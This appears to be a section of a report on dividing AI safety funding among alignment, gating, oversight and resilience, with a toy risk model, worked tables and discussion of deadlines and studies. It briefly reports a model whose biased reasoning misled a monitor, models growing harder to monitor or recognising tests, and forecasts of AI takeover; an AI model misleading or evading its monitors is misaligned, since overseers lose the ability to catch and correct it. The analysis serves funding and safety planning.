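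Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones out of circulation. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight model that no American gate covers. They also want to reform institutions, which could help against the gradual loss of human influence that the other three interventions don't address.

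It is hard to check whether resilience is the most neglected area. The paper count has no subfield for it. The closest category, biorisk, has three papers, but researchers who study pandemics or power grids wouldn't normally submit their work to a machine learning conference. The claim appears in the announcement of STABL, a new research organisation that plans to work on resilience, so its founders have a stake in the answer.

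Large funders have begun to pay for resilience work. The OpenAI Foundation says it is finalising more than $130 million in grants through its AI resilience programme. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far in 2026, up from $65 million in 2025. Governments have also given some support, though UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces only 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

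The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people as well as biological and cyber defence, so part of the $130 million could go to alignment research under another name. The foundation also announced $25 billion for societal resilience and curing diseases combined, but did not say how much each will get. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, describes the whole sum as committed to societal resilience.

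Woollaston gathered views from more than 50 experts, who did not fully agree on what AI resilience means. A backup team takes it to mean restoring files after an AI agent deletes them, while a security team thinks of controlling what agents can access. Kapoor and colleagues could be right about how neglected resilience is under a narrow definition, such as preparing specifically for shocks caused by AI, but they are probably wrong under a broad one, which would have to include existing government spending. If funders can divide the field as finely as they like, there is a strong case that control, with nine papers and 11 staff, is even more neglected.

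The amount of work needed is also changing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. If a power company hands more of its operations to AI each year, its resilience budget can grow and still cover a smaller share of what could go wrong. A funder should therefore compare spending with the number of systems that need protection, as well as with spending on other safeguards.

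## When to concentrate a budget and when to spread it

Counting papers or staff can show where work is scarce, but a funder still has to decide how to divide the budget. The four-pathway example is small enough to work through completely. Its pathways are a misaligned model that causes harm after release (55% of the risk), a misaligned model used internally by its developer (20%), misuse of a released model (15%) and a gradual loss of human influence (10%).

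Suppose a funder has three equal sums of money. Each sum buys one halving of the chance that a chosen safeguard fails, and the safeguards fail independently. If the funder buys a halvings for alignment, g for gating and o for oversight, then:

% of risk left = 55 ÷ 2^(a+g+o) + 20 ÷ 2^(a+o) + 15 ÷ 2^(g+o) + 10

| Plan | Misaligned, released | Misaligned, internal | Misuse | Gradual loss | Total left |
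|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on oversight | 6.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 10 | 21% |
| Two on oversight, one on alignment | 6.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 10 | 23% |
| One on each | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 26% |
| Three on alignment | 6.9 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10 | 34% |
| Three on gating | 6.9 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 10 | 39% |

Every plan cuts the largest pathway from 55% to 6.9%, because all three safeguards protect against it. The plans differ only on misuse, which alignment doesn't reduce, and internal use, which gating doesn't reduce. Oversight reduces both, so the best plan puts the whole budget into oversight.

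The advantage doesn't last. After three halvings of oversight, gradual loss of influence makes up almost half of the remaining risk. A fourth halving of oversight would remove 5.6 points and a fifth only 2.8, whereas halving gradual loss of influence would remove 5. If anyone knew how to do that for the same price, it would be the better purchase from the fifth sum onwards.

### If later halvings cost more

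Under the logarithmic returns described earlier, later halvings would cost more than the first. Suppose a second halving of the same safeguard costs two sums. The whole budget then buys only two halvings of oversight, which leave 90 ÷ 4 + 10 = 32.5% of the risk. One halving of each safeguard still costs three sums and leaves 26%, so spreading the budget is better in this case.

The funder should start to spread the budget at much less than double the price. Once oversight failures have been halved, halving them again removes 22.5 points of risk, while halving alignment failures for the first time would remove 18.75. Oversight's broad coverage therefore justifies paying up to 1.2 times as much for its second halving as for the alignment halving. This 1.2 is the ratio of their attributable fractions, 90% to 75%. A funder who expects costs to rise by more than 20% from one halving to the next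 should diversify early.

### If oversight might not work

Oversight may also fail in a way that more spending can't fix. Mythos 5's biased reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and AISI has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Let q be the chance that the extra oversight does nothing against misaligned models, though it still works against human misuse. Every halving again costs the same amount.

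If oversight is useless in this way, spending three halvings on it leaves the two misalignment pathways at their full 55% and 20%. Misuse falls to 15 ÷ 8 = 1.9%, gradual loss stays at 10%, and the total is 87%. The other plans do better in this case.

| Plan | Left if oversight works | Left if it does nothing against misaligned models | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on oversight | 21% | 87% | Below 5% |
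| Two on oversight, one on alignment | 23% | 51% | 5% to 15% |
| One on each | 26% | 38% | 15% to 32% |
| Two on alignment, one on gating | 29% | 29% | Above 32% |

"Best" here means the lowest average risk. Each boundary is the value of q at which a switch adds as much risk on average as it removes. Moving the first sum from oversight to alignment adds 1.875 points of risk if oversight works and removes 35.625 points if it doesn't, so the first boundary is 1.875 ÷ (1.875 + 35.625), or 5%. The next two are 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 13.75), about 15%, and 3.75 ÷ (3.75 + 8.125), about 32%.

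So putting the whole budget into oversight is no longer the best choice if there is a one in 20 chance that oversight is useless. The true boundaries may be even lower, because the total risk is probably higher if oversight can't stop misaligned models. If the risk were twice as high in that case, the boundaries would fall to about 3%, 8% and 19%.

A cautious funder might ignore q and compare worst cases. Three halvings of oversight could leave 87% of the risk, while two of alignment and one of gating leave 29% whether or not oversight works. If oversight does work, the second plan leaves 8 percentage points more risk than the first. But the 29% depends on the example's assumption that alignment research can't fail in the same way. If alignment research also did nothing against misaligned models, the second plan would leave 65%.

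Another cautious rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen plan and the plan that would have been best in hindsight. The plan that does this, which is not in the table, uses two halvings of alignment and one of oversight, and it is never more than 7 points worse than the best choice. It is not the best plan on average for any value of q, so it suits only someone who has no idea what q is.

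Rising costs and doubts about oversight together strengthen the case for spreading the budget. If a second halving costs twice as much as the first, the best plan is to buy one halving for each safeguard, whatever the value of q.

### General conditions

Concentrating the budget on one safeguard makes sense when it covers most of the pathways to harm, each further halving of its failure rate stays cheap, and the funder is nearly certain that it works. It can also make sense when a safeguard is worth little until it is complete. A small, isolated group of researchers may achieve almost nothing, and a half-finished alignment technique may not reduce risk at all. Splitting the money between two such projects could leave both with too little to help.

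Spreading a budget makes sense when halving the risk that the favourite safeguard leaves would cost noticeably more than the previous halving, when different safeguards cover different pathways to harm, or when the favourite might not work at all. The safeguards also need different weaknesses. Three monitoring projects that all read a model's written reasoning could all fail for the same reason, so splitting the budget among them would add little protection against that failure.

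A larger budget is also a reason to spread, as with the three defence layers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds a related pattern when it models where a developer should get computing power for safety. In one version of the model, if the safety budget is below about 29%, the developer should keep capability research at its 50% share and take the computing power from serving customers. If the budget is about 35% or more, the developer should cut capability research as well.

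### The dispute over portfolios

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued for diversifying AI safety research when nobody knew what kind of system advanced AI would be. She identified several assumptions on which research groups differed, including how closely future systems would resemble current ones. People who expect a close resemblance tend to run experiments on today's systems, while others tend to work from first principles. Groups also differed on whether developers should specify a concept such as "harm" directly or have a system learn it from data, and on whether an AI would be one unified agent or many separately trained parts.

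On this view, a line of research is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that others have left out. Krakovna gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also thought that too few people were working on modular systems. She suggested that grantmakers could keep the field diverse by filtering proposals for quality and then choosing by lottery among those that pass.

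The argument for concentrating a budget is that a funder who thinks one option is much better should give it everything. The economist Steven Landsburg argued the same about charity in general in *Giving your all* (1997). He wrote that a donor who cares about the recipients should keep giving to the most worthy cause, provided that the gift is small compared with the size of the problem. A hundred dollars hardly changes how much good the next hundred will do, so the best cause for the first gift is still the best for the second.

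*The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof that a small donor does best by giving everything to the charity where an extra dollar does the most good. If the total good done depends smoothly on how much each charity receives, then the good added by a small enough gift is approximately linear in the amount given to each. Uncertainty about how much good a dollar does at each charity doesn't change the conclusion, because the donor can use a best estimate for each.

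The comparison with investment portfolios is therefore misleading in one respect. Investors diversify because they dislike large swings in their wealth and will accept a lower average return to avoid them. Someone who wants the lowest probability of catastrophe has no such reason to diversify. In the example, putting everything into oversight has a far worse worst case than any other plan, but it is still the right plan if q is 3%.

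But the proof against splitting only holds when the gift is small. Spending enough to halve oversight's failures three times cuts them to an eighth, which changes how much good the next sum will do. *The one charity theorem* allows for this exception, and for projects that need a known amount to succeed. If the amount needed is unpredictable, that is not a reason to split, because a small donor who doesn't know what others will give can only slightly raise the chance of reaching it.

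The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Krakovna was mostly describing what a field should do and Landsburg what one donor should do. They still disagree about how much better the favourite is. Someone confident that q is 1% can reasonably put all three sums into oversight. Krakovna argued that such confidence is rarely justified in AI safety, because nobody has seen the systems the research is meant to protect against.

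### One funder or a whole field

If a donor's gift prevents one in 1,000 of the failures of whichever safeguard receives it, giving it to alignment removes 0.075% of the original risk. Giving it to oversight removes 0.09% if oversight works against misaligned models and 0.015% if it doesn't, which has probability q. The donor should give everything to oversight if q is below 20% and everything to alignment if q is above that. Splitting the gift or giving it to gating is never better than following this rule.

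Suppose that q is 10% and that many such donors together hold the three sums. If they all decide at once, each will choose oversight, and together they will leave an average of 27.8% of the risk. Two halvings of oversight and one of alignment would have left 25.9%. Oversight is the right choice for a donor giving alone, but the combined gifts are too concentrated.

Donors do better when they can see earlier gifts. Once others have given enough to halve oversight's failures, the next gift does as much good for alignment as for oversight, so later donors should fund both between them. Each donor can still give to only one, as long as they all have up-to-date information about earlier gifts. The rapid growth in safety funding makes it hard to keep that information current, since a large grant can close a gap before smaller donors hear of it.

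*Doing good together*, a guide to coordination by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the habit of treating everyone else's choices as fixed "single-player" thinking. It recommends that members of a community work out the best way to divide the community's effort, then ask what each of them can do to move the actual division closer to it. Someone with a medical background who thinks AI is the more pressing danger might still do more good by working on pandemics, if other people are better placed to work on AI.

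80,000 Hours also offers a sample split across global problems, for a community that agrees completely on which matters most. The top problem gets about 40%, the next one or two get 23%, research on priorities gets 12%, neglected areas that might later become important get 15%, and areas with a high chance of success get 10%. These are rough guesses that could easily change by 10 percentage points or more. They cover causes as different as AI and global health, so a funder shouldn't copy them for safeguards on overlapping pathways. But they illustrate how people can agree completely on the top priority without all needing to work on it.

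Donors who only fill gaps may also end up waiting for each other. If each expects others to pay for a good project, all of them may hold back, and the project's leaders spend months raising money. One remedy is for each interested donor to cover a share of the gap proportional to their total giving. Another is for the donors to agree on a standard and fund anything above it as soon as they find it. In both cases, 80,000 Hours recommends that a donor provide no more than about half of a project's funding, so that the project doesn't depend too heavily on them.

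Researchers can't divide their working lives as easily as a foundation can divide its money. In a talk on portfolios for AI safety, Cotton-Barratt (2017) advised that most projects, and perhaps most individuals, should have one main scenario in mind, while the community covers several. Planning for a particular scenario can reveal opportunities that vague preparation for all of them would miss. He added that people should check that their work doesn't do damage in the other scenarios. For example, announcing that AI is definitely five years away might help if that were true, but would make later warnings less credible if it weren't.

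### What a deadline changes

The plans above ignore how long each halving takes to arrive. A halving protects only against the risk that is still ahead when the work takes effect:

share of risk left = share that comes before the work takes effect + half of the rest

The table compares two assumptions about timing, one in which the risk is spread evenly over the next three years and one in which it is spread evenly over 30.

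| Time until the work takes effect | Left, if the risk falls within 3 years | Left, if the risk falls within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 67% | 52% |
| 2 years | 83% | 53% |
| 5 years | 100% | 58% |

A five-year project loses only a little of its value if transformative AI is 30 years away, but all of it if the AI arrives in three. Cotton-Barratt made the same point about careers. He thought someone planning a computer science degree and then a doctorate would be too late if transformative AI were less than ten years away.

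Some well-informed people now think the deadline could be very short. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. In an interview a week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

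Suppose the risk is spread evenly over three years, alignment research takes two years to have any effect, and improvements to oversight and gating work immediately. The best plan then stays the same if q is below 5% and changes if q is higher.

| q | Best plan without delays | Best plan with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Three on oversight | Three on oversight |
| 10% | Two on oversight, one on alignment | Two on oversight, one on gating |
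| 30% | One on each | One on oversight, two on gating |
| 70% | Two on alignment, one on gating | Three on gating |

Alignment no longer appears in any of the best plans, and gating replaces it as the hedge against oversight being useless. Gating is a worse hedge because it does nothing about models that developers use internally. At a q of 70%, the best plan leaves 39% of the risk instead of 29%. The assumption that gating improves at once is also optimistic, because a law or a reliable test can take a long time.

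A slowdown in AI development would restore some of the value of slow projects. If a one-year pause delayed all of the risk by a year, a two-year project would leave 67% of the risk instead of 83%. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks the security work would take months, possibly six to 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking as a private citizen and conceded that few people share his view.

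A funder can give weight to Christiano's forecast without accepting it. Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying each scenario's probability by the difference one's work would make in it. Suppose a fast project would remove 10% of the risk whether the deadline is short or long, and a slow one would remove 25% if there is time to finish and nothing otherwise. If the total risk is the same under either deadline, the slow project is better only when the chance of having enough time is above 40%. This comparison applies only to the next grant, because the best fast projects run out as more people take them up. Even if short deadlines are likely, the field should therefore keep some people on slow work.

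Some research may also be better done later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that can pause to do safety research early or late. Stronger models can make late research more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date. In one case the paper considers, half of the knowledge survives each unit of progress in capability, so only a quarter would survive two. But waiting leaves the first models without the protection that early research would give them.

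According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. Money saved for that period might buy far more research than it would now, but only if people still have enough control to use the results. Oversight of the AI systems doing that research is therefore worth funding early.

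### When to pay for a study

Since the best plan depends on q, a funder might spend some of the money on finding out whether oversight works against misaligned models. As in the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel, this research is worth at most the average gain from knowing the answer in advance, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information.

If q is 20%, the best plan without a study is one halving of each safeguard, which leaves 28.0% of the risk on average. If a study first showed whether oversight works, the funder would put everything into oversight if it does, leaving 21.25%, and otherwise choose two halvings of alignment and one of gating, leaving 29.375%. The average is then 0.8 × 21.25 + 0.2 × 29.375 = 22.9%, so the study would reduce the average remaining risk by 5.1 percentage points.

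If the funder pays for the study out of the third sum, the remaining money buys less than a full halving. The last column below shows the most the study could cost and still be worth buying, assuming that any fraction of a sum buys the same fraction of a halving.

| q | Value of a certain answer | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 points | 7% of one sum |
| 5% | 2.9 points | 33% |
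| 20% | 5.1 points | 54% |
| 32% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| 50% | 4.1 points | 43% |
| 80% | 1.6 points | 19% |

The study is most valuable near 32%, where the funder is close to giving up on oversight altogether, and least valuable where the answer is already fairly clear. It isn't worth a whole sum at any value of q, because with only three sums, each halving still removes a lot of risk, and no study can make up for losing one.

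That changes with a larger budget. Suppose the funder has six sums and the study costs one. At a q of 20%, the best use of six halvings leaves 14.25% of the risk, while a perfect study and five halvings leave 13.84%. The study is the better purchase when q is between about 7% and 38%. By the sixth sum, another halving removes much less risk than the first did, but a wrong choice of safeguard would waste several sums.

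Real studies leave some uncertainty. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies testing AI products, therefore treats the value of perfect information as only an upper bound on a study's value and considers what the particular experiment could teach. If a pilot costs more than its information is worth, it should go ahead only for another reason.

Suppose a study of oversight gives the right answer 80% of the time, and q, the probability that oversight is useless, starts at 20%. If the study finds that oversight is useless, q rises to 50% and the funder should switch to alignment and gating. If it finds that oversight works, q falls to about 6%, and the best plan is two halvings of oversight and one of alignment. The average risk left is 26.25%, an improvement of 1.75 points, which is about a third of the improvement from a study that is always right.

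A study that couldn't change the plan would be worth nothing for this decision. At a q of 20%, that includes any study that could only move the estimate to somewhere between 16% and 31%, since one halving of each safeguard is the best plan across that range. A study that measures the wrong thing would also be worth nothing here. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* gives the example of a trial run that reveals a system's errors but not its business value, when the decision depends on value. Testing monitors on models that recognise the test could be a similar mistake, because the funder needs to know whether monitors catch models that are trying to avoid them in real use.

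The calculation also needs a starting value for q, which funders may not have. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) derives a rule for such cases. In one of its examples, a follow-up study of a charity programme, the rule compares the cost of the follow-up with a figure calculated from the first study's result, its margin of error and the relative size of the two studies. The rule needs no prior estimate of whether the programme works, but it does need a first study that measures the effect, and nobody has one for oversight of highly capable misaligned models.

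Several funders can use the same answer, so a study can be worth buying for a field even if no single funder would pay for it. If ten funders each faced the choice in the example with a q of 20%, an accurate study could cost more than five sums and still be worth buying together. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough rule, that a community should spend 5% to 30% of its resources on gaining information, including trials of new approaches.

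With a short deadline, though, more of the risk arrives while a funder waits for the answer. If the risk falls evenly over three years and a funder holds back all three sums for a one-year study, a third of the risk arrives before any of the money is spent. Even if the study gives a perfect answer, the average risk left at a q of 20% is 48.6%, compared with 28.0% from spending everything at the start. A study that takes that long should run alongside the spending, with only a small part of the budget held back for its result.
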